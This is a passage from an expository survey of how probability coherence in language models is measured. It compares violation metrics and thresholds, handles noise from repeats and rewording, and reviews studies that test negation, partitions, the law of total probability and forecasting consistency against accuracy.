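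Other researchers avoid most of these problems by choosing questions whose links are certain. The links between Andrews and Sarkar's ranges of stock returns follow from arithmetic. Li and colleagues ask which of three labels fits a text and state in every question that exactly one applies. In *Latent Coherence*, a preprint on the law of total probability, Potash (2026) generates most of the test cases from known probabilities. However, these questions are less like the ones people ask. For more natural cases, Potash had one language model split 1,500 published claims into independent parts and audit the results, then had a model from another company check them again, which left 849 claims.

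Even a sound question can produce a false violation if software misreads the reply. Some models give their answer first and then explain it using other numbers, so a program may record the wrong number. When Potash applied revised rules for reading replies, 125 of one model's 1,890 recorded answers changed, and Potash checked each change against the text of the reply.

### Four scores for the same answers

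Let p be the stated probability of an event and q the stated probability of its negation. The simplest score is the absolute gap, |p + q − 1|. A second compares log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). This is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. For a coherent pair the two log-odds cancel, so the gap is

|ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(q/(1 − q))|.

Paleka and colleagues propose two more. Their market metric imagines a trader dealing with a market maker, who quotes the model's probabilities as prices and changes them as the trader buys or sells. Moving an event's price from f to r earns the trader ln(r/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The metric is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. The moving prices limit the profit, so this metric, unlike the arbitrage profit, needs no cap on stakes. For a negation it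 is

market metric = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If the answers are 0.5 for the event and 0.6 for its negation, the trader does best by moving the event's price to about 0.449 and the negation's to about 0.551. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the event's price and gains 0.1167 on the negation's. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.0962 on the event's price and loses 0.0861 on the negation's. The profit is about 0.010 either way.

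The frequentist metric imagines a forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. Such estimates vary by chance, most of all near 50%, so the metric divides the gap by a term proportional to the variation expected:

frequentist metric = |p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model is certain of both answers. The four scores can differ greatly on pairs with the same absolute gap:

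| Answers | Absolute gap | Log-odds gap | Market metric | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 and 0.989 | 0.01 | 2.41 | 0.0054 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The last two pairs both miss 1 by 0.1, but the market metric is more than five times higher for 0.89 and 0.01. Those answers put the chance that the event won't happen at 11% and 1%, an elevenfold difference, while 0.5 and 0.6 put it at 50% and 60%. The higher score is useful to someone who compares rare risks or multiplies probabilities along a chain of events, because ratios matter there. It is less useful to an insurer who will pay $1,000 if the event doesn't happen. The insurer's expected payments are $110 and $10 under the first pair and $500 and $600 under the second. The difference is $100 in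 both cases, proportional to the absolute gap.

The log-odds gap gives the most weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, and becomes infinite when a model answers exactly 0 or 1. Testers therefore clip the answers, usually to between 0.01 and 0.99, and the choice of limits can change the result. Clipping the 0.001 in the second row to 0.01 reduces the log-odds gap from 2.41 to 0.10. When Potash moved the lower limit from 0.01 to 0.001 and the upper limit from 0.99 to 0.999, one model's average rose from 0.26 to 0.37 and it swapped ranks with another model.

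Paleka and colleagues' two metrics also apply to rules that multiply estimates. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.4, B a probability of 0.5 if A happens, and "A and B" a probability of 0.3. The first two multiply to 0.2, not 0.3, so the answers conflict. The market metric is 0.013 and the frequentist metric 0.18, close to the scores for 0.5 and 0.6. This common scale lets a tester add up results from different rules, which would be hard to justify with raw gaps.

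For small gaps, the market metric is roughly half the square of the frequentist metric. Doubling a gap therefore roughly quadruples the market metric, so a few large violations can account for most of a model's average.

### Choosing a threshold

Scoring an answer as a pass or a fail requires a threshold. Paleka and colleagues fail a set of answers if its market metric is 0.01 or more. They chose this value because it corresponds to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. For the frequentist metric, they assume a forecaster who runs 400 simulations and allow 2.58 standard deviations, which gives a threshold of 0.129. If the forecaster really ran those simulations, about one coherent pair in a hundred would fail by chance.

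Under these thresholds, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 fail on both metrics, while 0.5 and 0.59 just pass. Near the extremes, 0.04 and 0.99 fail on both, although their sum exceeds 1 by only 0.03.

The share of answers that fail a check doesn't show how large the failures are. In Li and colleagues' study, one set of answers had a smaller share of misses above 0.1 than another, but its average gap was almost twice as large. Which set ranks higher therefore depends on which figure a tester reports. If a program will act on the answers, counting contradictory actions may be more useful. A program with a 50% cut-off would accept both a claim and its negation if the model gave each 0.55. If the model gave them 0.89 and 0.01, the program would accept only the claim, although both pairs miss a sum of one by 0.1.

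The choice of 400 simulations sets how strict the threshold is. Paleka and colleagues didn't estimate how much any model's answers vary, so their threshold can't show whether a particular model's violations are larger than its own noise. Checking that requires asking the model the same questions again.

### Rounding and repeated questions

Rounding alone can break a constraint. If the probabilities of three equally likely outcomes are each rounded to 0.33, they sum to 0.99. Rounding moves each answer by at most half a unit in the last decimal place. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimals, so rounding could account for an arbitrage profit of at most 0.00005, far less than they found for any model they tested.

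Models also tend to repeat certain numbers. When Li and colleagues asked one model to write its probabilities, about 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. This can make a model look more coherent than it is, because 0.95 and 0.05 add to exactly 1.

Many models also give different answers when someone repeats the same question. Li and colleagues measure this with a noise floor, the violation that a coherent model would still show because its answers vary between repeats. They ask each question twice. If s₁ and s₂ are the two answers to "is the label X?", and n₁ and n₂ are the answers to "is the label not X?", then

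noise floor = average of |(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2,

where the average is over the labels of each item and then over items. Any steady error is the same in both rounds, so the subtraction removes it and leaves only noise. The difference between two independent noisy totals varies √2 times as much as one of them, which is why the formula divides by √2. The correction is exact if the noise is independent and follows a normal distribution, and approximate otherwise.

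Suppose a model outputs 0.63 and 0.41 for two probabilities that must sum to one, then 0.58 and 0.40 in a second round. Its first violation is 0.04. The two sums differ by 0.06, so the noise floor for the pair is 0.06/√2, or about 0.042. If this pattern continued over many pairs, noise could explain the violations. Another model outputs 0.70 and 0.40 both times. Its violation is 0.10 and its floor is zero, so noise between repeats can't explain its error. One of the systems that Li and colleagues tested had an average violation about five times its floor.

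Averaging repeated answers reduces noise but not systematic error. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five rounds and found only a modest improvement, since 95% of their main model's answers were identical in all five.

### Changes of wording

A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question may still change that answer when someone rephrases the question. Potash measures this inconsistency using the law of total probability. The model estimates a probability P(X) directly. In separate sessions, it estimates how likely each hidden state z is, for example whether a news source is careful or careless, and how likely X is in each state. The residual r is the gap, in log-odds, between the direct estimate and the one implied by the other answers. A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probabilities are near 50%.

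Potash asks some of the cases in three wordings: "What is the probability that…", "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". For each case, the method calculates the mean of the three residuals and their variance, with the squared deviations divided by two. Over all the cases,

rewording noise² = average variance,

persistent residual² = average of (mean residual)² − (rewording noise²)/3.

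The subtraction is needed because the mean of three noisy residuals is rarely zero, even for a coherent model. Noise adds a third of its variance to the square of that mean. If the subtraction gives a negative result, Potash sets it to zero.

Here are two imaginary models with two cases each:

| | Residuals in case 1 | Residuals in case 2 | Rewording noise | Persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
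| Noisy but coherent | 0.6, 0, −0.3 | −0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Steady but incoherent | 0.30, 0.35, 0.25 | −0.30, −0.25, −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

For the noisy model, the means are 0.1 and −0.1, so the average of their squares is 0.01. A third of the average variance (0.165) is 0.055, which is more than enough to explain those means. For the steady model, the average square is 0.09 and the correction is less than 0.001. A test with only the first wording would rank the models in the wrong order, because the average size of the first residuals is 0.55 for the noisy model and 0.30 for the steady one.

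The steady model's errors also go in opposite directions, so subtracting a fixed amount from every direct estimate wouldn't help. Potash separates the persistent residual into a bias shared across cases, which this correction could remove, and a spread between cases, which would remain.

Two cases are far too few for a test. Setting negative results to zero also biases the estimate upwards, because a coherent model can score above zero by chance but never below it. Potash therefore treats incoherence as established only if a 95% interval excludes zero.

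Potash's "rewording noise" includes ordinary variation between repeats, because the study asked each wording only once. The three wordings are also very similar, so a larger change might alter answers that seemed steady. None of these corrections removes a false violation caused by a faulty link between questions. For example, if a supposed negation leaves out an outcome, the same gap will probably appear in every wording.

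Sensitivity to wording could be considered a real fault rather than noise. Paleka and colleagues treat it as a fault, since one of their rules requires equal answers to paraphrases. For a user who asks once, the total error matters, whatever its source. Separating noise from persistent error matters when someone can ask several times and average the answers, because averaging reduces only the noise.

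### Confident answers

If a model gives an event a probability of at least 0.95 and its negation at most 0.05, the absolute gap between their sum and 1 can't exceed 0.05. A less confident model that reasons equally well can have much larger gaps. A low average gap may therefore mean only that the model found most of the questions easy or had seen the answers in training. But a confident model can still have a large gap. If it gives 0.99 to both an event and its negation, the gap is 0.98.

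To deal with this, Li and colleagues also compare two systems on just the pairs where their probabilities for the unnegated question were within 0.10 of each other. The log-odds gap depends on clipping, so they use it as a secondary check.

Potash instead selects cases in which the true values of P(X) and of the hidden states' probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of X must also differ between the states by at least 0.10 to 0.15. Otherwise, a model could ignore the hidden state and still pass. For example, if X has a 60% chance whether the source is careful or careless, P(X) comes out at 60% for any probabilities of the two states that sum to one.

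### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

A language model can write a probability as a number, or a tester can read the probabilities the model calculates for its next token (a word or part of a word). For a yes-or-no question, Li and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "yes", do the same for "no", and rescale the two totals to sum to one.

Rescaling forces the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one within a question, so that sum isn't evidence of coherence. A test has to compare the probability of "yes" to the original question with the probability of "yes" to its negation. Rescaling can also exaggerate weak evidence. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3, "no" has 0.1 and other words share the remaining 0.6, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.75. Li and colleagues therefore record the combined probability of "yes" and "no" before rescaling and check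 whether their results hold when they exclude cases where it is low.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. In Li and colleagues' tests, one model's token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to less than 1 on average, while its written probabilities added up to more than 1. Averaging the two methods' results could hide both errors. If the token probabilities were 0.3 and 0.5 and the written ones were 0.7 and 0.5, the pairs would add up to 0.8 and 1.2, but their averages, 0.5 and 0.5, would add up to 1.

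The rest of the prompt can also affect the result. Andrews and Sarkar found that incoherence rose significantly when they added an irrelevant detail, such as the user's phone battery being at 70%. A violation therefore reflects both the model and how its estimates were elicited, so a fair comparison between models uses the same prompts and the same way of reading the answers.

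## Controlled tests of language models on linked questions

Wording changes people's probability estimates too. In one experiment, participants put the chance that a death in the United States results from cancer at 18%, from a heart attack at 22% and from other natural causes at 33%, a total of 73%. Other participants put the chance of death from any natural cause, which covers the same three categories, at 58%. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994), which provides a human baseline for tests of language models.

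### People and early language models

In support theory, each description of an event has a certain support, the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. A person who weighs A against B gives A the probability

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming possibilities one by one brings more evidence to mind than a general description does. Suppose "party A wins", "party B wins" and "neither wins" each have a support of 1, but "party A does not win" has a support of only 1.5 because it doesn't name the two ways it could happen. Someone who judges "party A wins" against its negation then gives it 1/2.5, or 40%, and gives the negation 60%, so the two add up to 100%. If the same holds for the other two results, each of them also gets 40%, and the three results add up to 120%. The theory therefore predicts that probabilities for an event and its negation will sum to 100%, but that those for three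 or more outcomes will sum to more.

Studies of people support both predictions. Numerous studies found that people's probabilities for two exhaustive events add up to about 1.0, as Windschitl noted in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000). For longer lists, *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a survey in which participants judged the probability of every possible diagnosis in three medical cases. The probabilities added up to more than 100% in all three cases, whichever response scale participants used, and the excess was larger when the list split "other" into specific diagnoses.

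Another theory, the Bayesian sampler, explains the same pattern without any effect of wording. It assumes that a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and mixes the result with a prior worth β imaginary cases in which it happens and β in which it doesn't. If the person's underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

This pulls every answer towards 50%. With N = 8 and β = 1, a probability of 10% becomes 18% and 90% becomes 82%, which still add up to 100%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* shows that the total for M exhaustive outcomes exceeds 1 by about (M − 2)β/(N + 2β). With the same N and β, the excess is zero for two outcomes, 0.1 for three and 0.2 for four.

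Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the human pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They wrote 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society. The models judged each event and several combinations in separate prompts, and the researchers put the answers into identities that should equal zero, such as

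P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B),

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The first identity has two positive and two negative terms, so a pull towards 50% cancels out. The second has two positive terms and one negative, so the pull leaves a remainder. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for both, which makes "B and not A" 0.2 and "A or B" 0.6. With the pull from the example above, the first identity gives 0.42 + 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.58 = 0, and the second gives 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10.

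All four models followed the human pattern. Their answers summed to nearly zero on balanced identities and to more than zero on identities with extra positive terms, and the deviation grew with the number of extra terms. Within each family the larger model deviated less, but neither GPT-4 nor the larger LLaMA-2 was fully coherent. When the team repeated each prompt five times, the answers varied most near 50%, as people's do.

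The resemblance doesn't show that the models reason as people do. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to everything would produce similar deviations, as would a model whose answers contained the right kind of random noise. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because next-word prediction can be described as a form of Bayesian inference, but they acknowledge that their data don't distinguish it from the noise explanation.

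### GPT-5 and human judges

GPT-5, a later model, departed sharply from the human pattern. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used data from 553 Americans who had judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states. For each person, the researchers asked GPT-5 the same 78 questions and told it to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state.

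People's probabilities for the two candidates in one state added up to a total that differed from 100% by 24.8 percentage points on average, compared with 0.004 points for GPT-5. For the four possible combinations of winners in two states, the average difference was 125 points for people and 0.1 for GPT-5. Answering 50% to all four would give a total of 200%, which is only 100 points too high, so a pull towards 50% can't by itself explain people's average error.

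The human result for two outcomes looks worse than the older studies suggest. Those studies mostly report the average total, in which one person's total of 120% cancels another's 80%, whereas Imannezhad and colleagues averaged how far each person's total was from 100%. Imannezhad and colleagues also note that people do better when a question states the negation explicitly. Their participants had to work out that "Trump wins Ohio" was in effect the negation of "Biden wins Ohio".

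Subtraction is a simpler explanation for GPT-5's near-perfect score than sound judgement. The six questions about single states came first, and the researchers gave the model a memory window of its seven most recent questions and answers. Its probability for the first candidate in a state was therefore still available when it reached the second, and it only had to subtract that number from 100. The comparison with people is reasonable because they also answered both questions in the same block, and their probabilities still didn't add up to 100. But it doesn't show that GPT-5 would be coherent in separate sessions. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the memory window to have only a minor effect but didn't test that.

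A version about unnamed candidates in 2028, run with 100 of the personas, tested whether knowledge of the 2020 result mattered. Complementarity was no worse in that version. In the main test, GPT-5 rated a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts in 18.8% of such judgements, even though it could see its recent answers.

### A model built to return probabilities

Li and colleagues asked each question separately. They mainly tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that reads a text and returns a probability for a declared question instead of writing a reply. They compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with publicly available weights. They took Qwen's probabilities both from its next-token probabilities and from numbers it wrote.

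The 160 items came from two public datasets. In 100 of them, the model had to classify one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither (neutral). For example, one item pairs the claim that routine screening will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse with the claim that routine screening has no effect on preventing it. Of 100 people who labelled this pair, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. In the other 60 items, the model had to classify passages from a biomedical paper as supporting a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question.

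For each of the three labels, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which label applied. Each question repeated that exactly one label was correct. The 480 pairs of a statement and its negation gave these results:

| | Average miss | Average total | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 31 | 1 |
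| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.736 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 0.122 | 1.054 | 47 | 10 |

A program that applied a 50% cut-off to Qwen's token probabilities would reject both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. The inconsistency was greatest for the entailment label. Qwen gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" an average of 0.42, which sum to 0.53 instead of 1.

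Jev's misses were largest when its probability for the plain statement was near 0.5. They averaged 0.142 when that probability was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's token probabilities were no more coherent at high confidence. On the 253 pairs where the two systems gave similar probabilities to the plain statement, Jev missed by 0.028 and Qwen by 0.257, so Jev's confidence doesn't explain the gap between them. The gap widened when Li and colleagues removed the labels "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are double negatives that a model might misread.

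Because exactly one of three labels applies, coherent answers about single labels must average one third, and coherent answers about their complements must average two thirds. A tester can therefore see which kind of question contributes most to the error without knowing any of the correct labels:

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
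| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is it Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev gave single labels too much probability, so its three answers for an item added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Its answers for X and "not X" came closer to adding up to 1. People show roughly the same pattern. A uniform pull towards 50% strong enough to produce a total of 1.14 would lower the average probability of the complement to 0.620. Jev's answers to "Y or Z" match that figure almost exactly, but its answers to "not X" don't. Support theory doesn't fully fit the results either, because it predicts that people will judge "Y or Z" likelier than "not X", and both systems gave "Y or Z" a lower probability.

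Qwen's token probabilities erred in the opposite direction, totalling only 0.71 across three labels. Its written probabilities were close to coherent for single labels but too high for negations. Their average total for negation pairs matched Jev's, but the errors came mostly from a different kind of question. A correction that worked for one system would therefore not work for the other.

Asking Jev which label applies avoids the excess, because the probabilities it gives in answer to that question always sum to 1. But they differed from its yes-or-no answers for the same labels by 0.09 on average, and rescaling the yes-or-no answers to sum to 1 didn't remove the difference. Users shouldn't apply a cut-off set for one format to the other. Jev's developer gives the same advice and doesn't claim that separate answers will be consistent.

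Jev also did no better when it saw all ten questions of an item in one request, and its average miss was again 0.064. By contrast, Andrews and Sarkar's main model became almost coherent when they put its stock questions into one query. Li and colleagues shuffled Jev's questions and gave them meaningless identifiers, and Jev may answer each one independently.

The comparison covers one version of Jev and one language model, Qwen, which Li and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. They did not test paraphrases. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the sums of its negation pairs differed from 1. Some of the incoherence may therefore come from sensitivity to wording in general rather than a failure to understand "not". Jev's answers were informative as well as coherent. Its most probable label matched the reference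 label on 63.8% of items, against 56.3% for Qwen.

### Reasoning about a hidden cause

In a negation or a partition, the question itself shows how the probabilities must fit together. Potash tested a case in which the model must first infer something the prompt leaves out. One item asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt states that such claims are true 30% of the time, that 65% of news sources are careful, and that careful sources are right in 85% of their reports and careless ones in 55%. It also gives the track records of three sources, without identifying which are careful. Two of them report that the plant will stay open and one that it will close.

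Potash asked five questions about this item in separate sessions. The exact answers follow from the stated numbers:

| Question | Exact answer |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the *Gazette*, one of the sources, careful? | 0.258 |
| Is it careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the *Gazette* is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the *Gazette* is careless? | 0.374 |

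They satisfy the law of total probability, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Suppose a model answers 0.40, 0.30, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.40. Its last four answers imply a closure probability of (0.30 × 0.10) + (0.70 × 0.40) = 0.31, but its first answer, the direct estimate, was 0.40. The residual is the gap between these two probabilities in log-odds, which here is 0.39.

Other items involved finding a fault in a pump or checking claims made up of several linked facts, with every name replaced by an invented one so that models couldn't rely on memory. Some versions stated every probability. Others used phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful". Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts:

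| Model | Average residual (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 |

The persistent residual is the part that remains across three wordings, after a correction for noise. It is a root mean square from a subset of the cases, so a few large errors can make it exceed the average residual. This happened with DeepSeek, which was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few. The 95% interval for the persistent residual excluded zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but most of GLM's came from answers that changed with the wording.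 A user could therefore reduce GLM's residual by asking several times, while most of Gemini's would remain.

Potash found that GPT and Opus were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. It found no significant difference between GPT and Opus, or among the other three. The sample was small, with 90 items used for the average residuals and 57 for the persistent ones.

Every model did well on plain calculation. No model's average residual exceeded 0.055 on the pump and news-source items that stated every probability. Vague language alone didn't cause large errors, since Gemini averaged 0.075 and Haiku 0.110 on pump items described in words. But they averaged 0.64 and 0.80 on the linked claims described in words, which require a model to turn words into numbers, judge several sources and combine several uncertain facts.

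The models passed simpler checks in almost all cases. Their probabilities for all the states of a hidden cause, such as "careful" and "careless", typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, even though Potash had asked for each in a separate session. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 removed at most about a quarter of any model's average residual, so checking only the sums would have missed most of the incoherence.

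Potash also asked what would happen if someone changed how a battery was charged. In one table of 300 batteries, 132 of the 196 charged slowly kept most of their capacity, or 67.35%. But one production line made longer-lasting batteries and also charged more of its batteries slowly. After adjustment for production line, the chance that a randomly chosen battery would last if charged slowly is 60.5%. DeepSeek gave every figure needed for the adjustment correctly but answered the direct question with the unadjusted rate, 67.35%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. These were the only notable failures in this group.

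Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT and Opus used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900 and came third. Models differ in many other ways, so Potash compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wording that prompted more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent than answers to the others. Potash didn't run an experiment that deliberately varied the amount of reasoning, which would have given stronger evidence.

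### Residuals and errors

Because Potash's items have exact answers, they can show whether incoherent answers are also less accurate. Across 130 cases, every model's error tended to be larger where its residual was larger. The table compares the average error, in log-odds, of the direct answer with that of the estimate implied by the other answers:

| Model | Rank correlation | Direct error, residual up to 0.1 | Direct error, residual above 0.5 | Implied error, residual above 0.5 | Cases above 0.5 |
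|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 32 |

Part of this relationship is arithmetic. The distance between two estimates can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth, so

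|residual| ≤ direct error + implied error.

A residual above 0.5 therefore means that at least one of the two errors is above 0.25. Both quantities in the correlation also depend on the direct answer. If the two estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, a large residual would often result from a large direct error, and the rank correlation would be a little under 0.4. Haiku's 0.40 is about equal to this benchmark, while GPT's 0.62 is well above it. The benchmark is rough, because it would be lower if the two estimates shared mistakes and higher if the direct answers were less accurate than the other estimates.

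The mix of items probably explains some of the rest. On items that gave every probability, errors averaged about 0.1 across the models and residuals were mostly small. On items described in words, errors were about 0.7 and most models had larger residuals. A user could predict some of that difference just by noticing that the prompt was vague. A stronger test would measure whether less accurate answers have larger residuals when the questions are equally difficult.

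A large residual is still a useful warning, since the inequality holds for any items. But like other violations, it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. The imaginary model's direct answer was wrong, since the truth was 0.307. If it had answered 0.31 directly while its other answers implied 0.40, the residual would have been the same size, but the direct answer would have been nearly right.

When Gemini's residual was above 0.5, the implied estimate was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases. For Haiku, it was closer in only 28%. Over all the cases, always replacing the direct answer with the implied one would reduce the average error for only three of the seven models, by at most 0.07, and would increase it for others.

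A small residual is only limited evidence that the direct answer is accurate. When the residual was 0.1 or less, the direct answers were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The parts and the direct answer can contain the same mistake, for example when a model gives too much weight to a source's short track record in both.

### Artificial and natural questions

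The experimenters controlled the links between these questions, so a faulty link can't explain the violations. But the questions are also easier than ordinary ones, because someone who asks whether a contract is valid, and later whether it is void, won't usually tell the model that these are the only possibilities.

The averages also depend on the experimenter's mix of questions. Potash left out cases with probabilities near 0 or 1, so people who ask mostly easy questions may see smaller gaps. Gemini's persistent residual was 0.09 on prompts that gave every number and 0.35 on prompts that used words, while DeepSeek's was 0.36 and 0.19. Gemini would therefore appear more coherent than DeepSeek on a test made up only of calculations and less coherent on one made up only of verbal descriptions, although the intervals around these figures are wide.

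Verbal descriptions also make accuracy harder to measure. Potash calculated the exact answers from hidden numbers that the model saw only as words such as "usually". A model that takes "usually" to mean 70% when the hidden number is 85% will appear inaccurate even if its reasoning is sound. The residual doesn't have this problem, because it compares the model's answers only with each other.

Unlike real events, artificial items provide a correct probability for a single case. The correct answer for the textile plant is 30.7%. If a model gave a real plant a 31% chance of closing and it closed, the squared error would be 0.48, but that one result would not show whether the forecast was poor or the event was unlikely.

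## Forecasts of real events: consistency compared with accuracy

Judging a forecaster on real events takes hundreds of questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast. For distant events, it also takes years. Constraint checks could shorten the wait if forecasters that break fewer constraints are also more accurate. This isn't guaranteed, because coherent answers can still be badly wrong, so researchers test it by scoring a group of forecasters on both coherence and accuracy and comparing the results.

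Studies usually summarise the comparison as a correlation, which is 1 when two scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. A rank correlation uses only the order of the forecasters on each score. Lower is better for both violations and Brier scores, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

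### The first forecasting checks

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts, chess evaluations and legal judgements without outcomes to compare them with. For the forecasts, they gave 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked the models to reason before answering, repeated each query and took the median answer.

There were four checks. The first used 175 pairs of a question and its negation, and the second used 104 questions with three paraphrases each. A third asked about 50 quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest or the men's 100-metre record, in five years from 2025 to 2040. The last used 51 sets of questions to test Bayes' rule,

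P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A),

which holds because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. Each check had a violation score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a strong violation:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
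| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between repeats explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. The newer model did better on every check, though only slightly on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues concluded that complicated checks may still reveal errors as models improve. But the rows aren't directly comparable, because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation. If the two sides are 0.20 and 0.15, the score is √0.05, or about 0.22, which is a strong violation. A negation pair with the same gap of 0.05 would be far below the threshold.

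Making GPT-4 more consistent on negation didn't make it more consistent on the other checks. When the researchers told it to write out the opposite question first and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and Bayes' rule violations didn't change significantly. A good score on negation may therefore mean only that a model has a good procedure for negations.

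The chess tests gave mixed evidence on whether stronger systems are more consistent. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions with only one legal move, playing that move shouldn't change the rating, but it shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of cases. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should also leave the rating unchanged, but it shifted by that much in 0.6% of cases. When the researchers let Leela search eight times as many positions, which makes it play better, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But they found that among engines of different designs, stronger ones were not necessarily more consistent. The evidence for this is limited, since Leela and Stockfish, another engine, use ratings that can't be compared directly.

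In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail and then granted it after the researchers made the suspect's record worse. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to how little information each case contained, which let the model apply a simple rule. Such a rule can give consistent decisions that are still legally wrong. A second model, which predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation, was less stable. When the researchers reworded the most influential fact in a case, the model reversed half of its "no violation" predictions but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

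### Ten checks compared with outcomes

Paleka and colleagues were the first to compare consistency with accuracy systematically. They used their 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 of those written from news articles. All of these questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of linked questions, 500 for each of ten rules. The researchers left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including very bad forecasters would have made the correlation look stronger.

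The table gives the correlation between each check's market metric and the Brier score. The last two columns show how often o1-mini failed the check, with a market metric of 0.01 or more:

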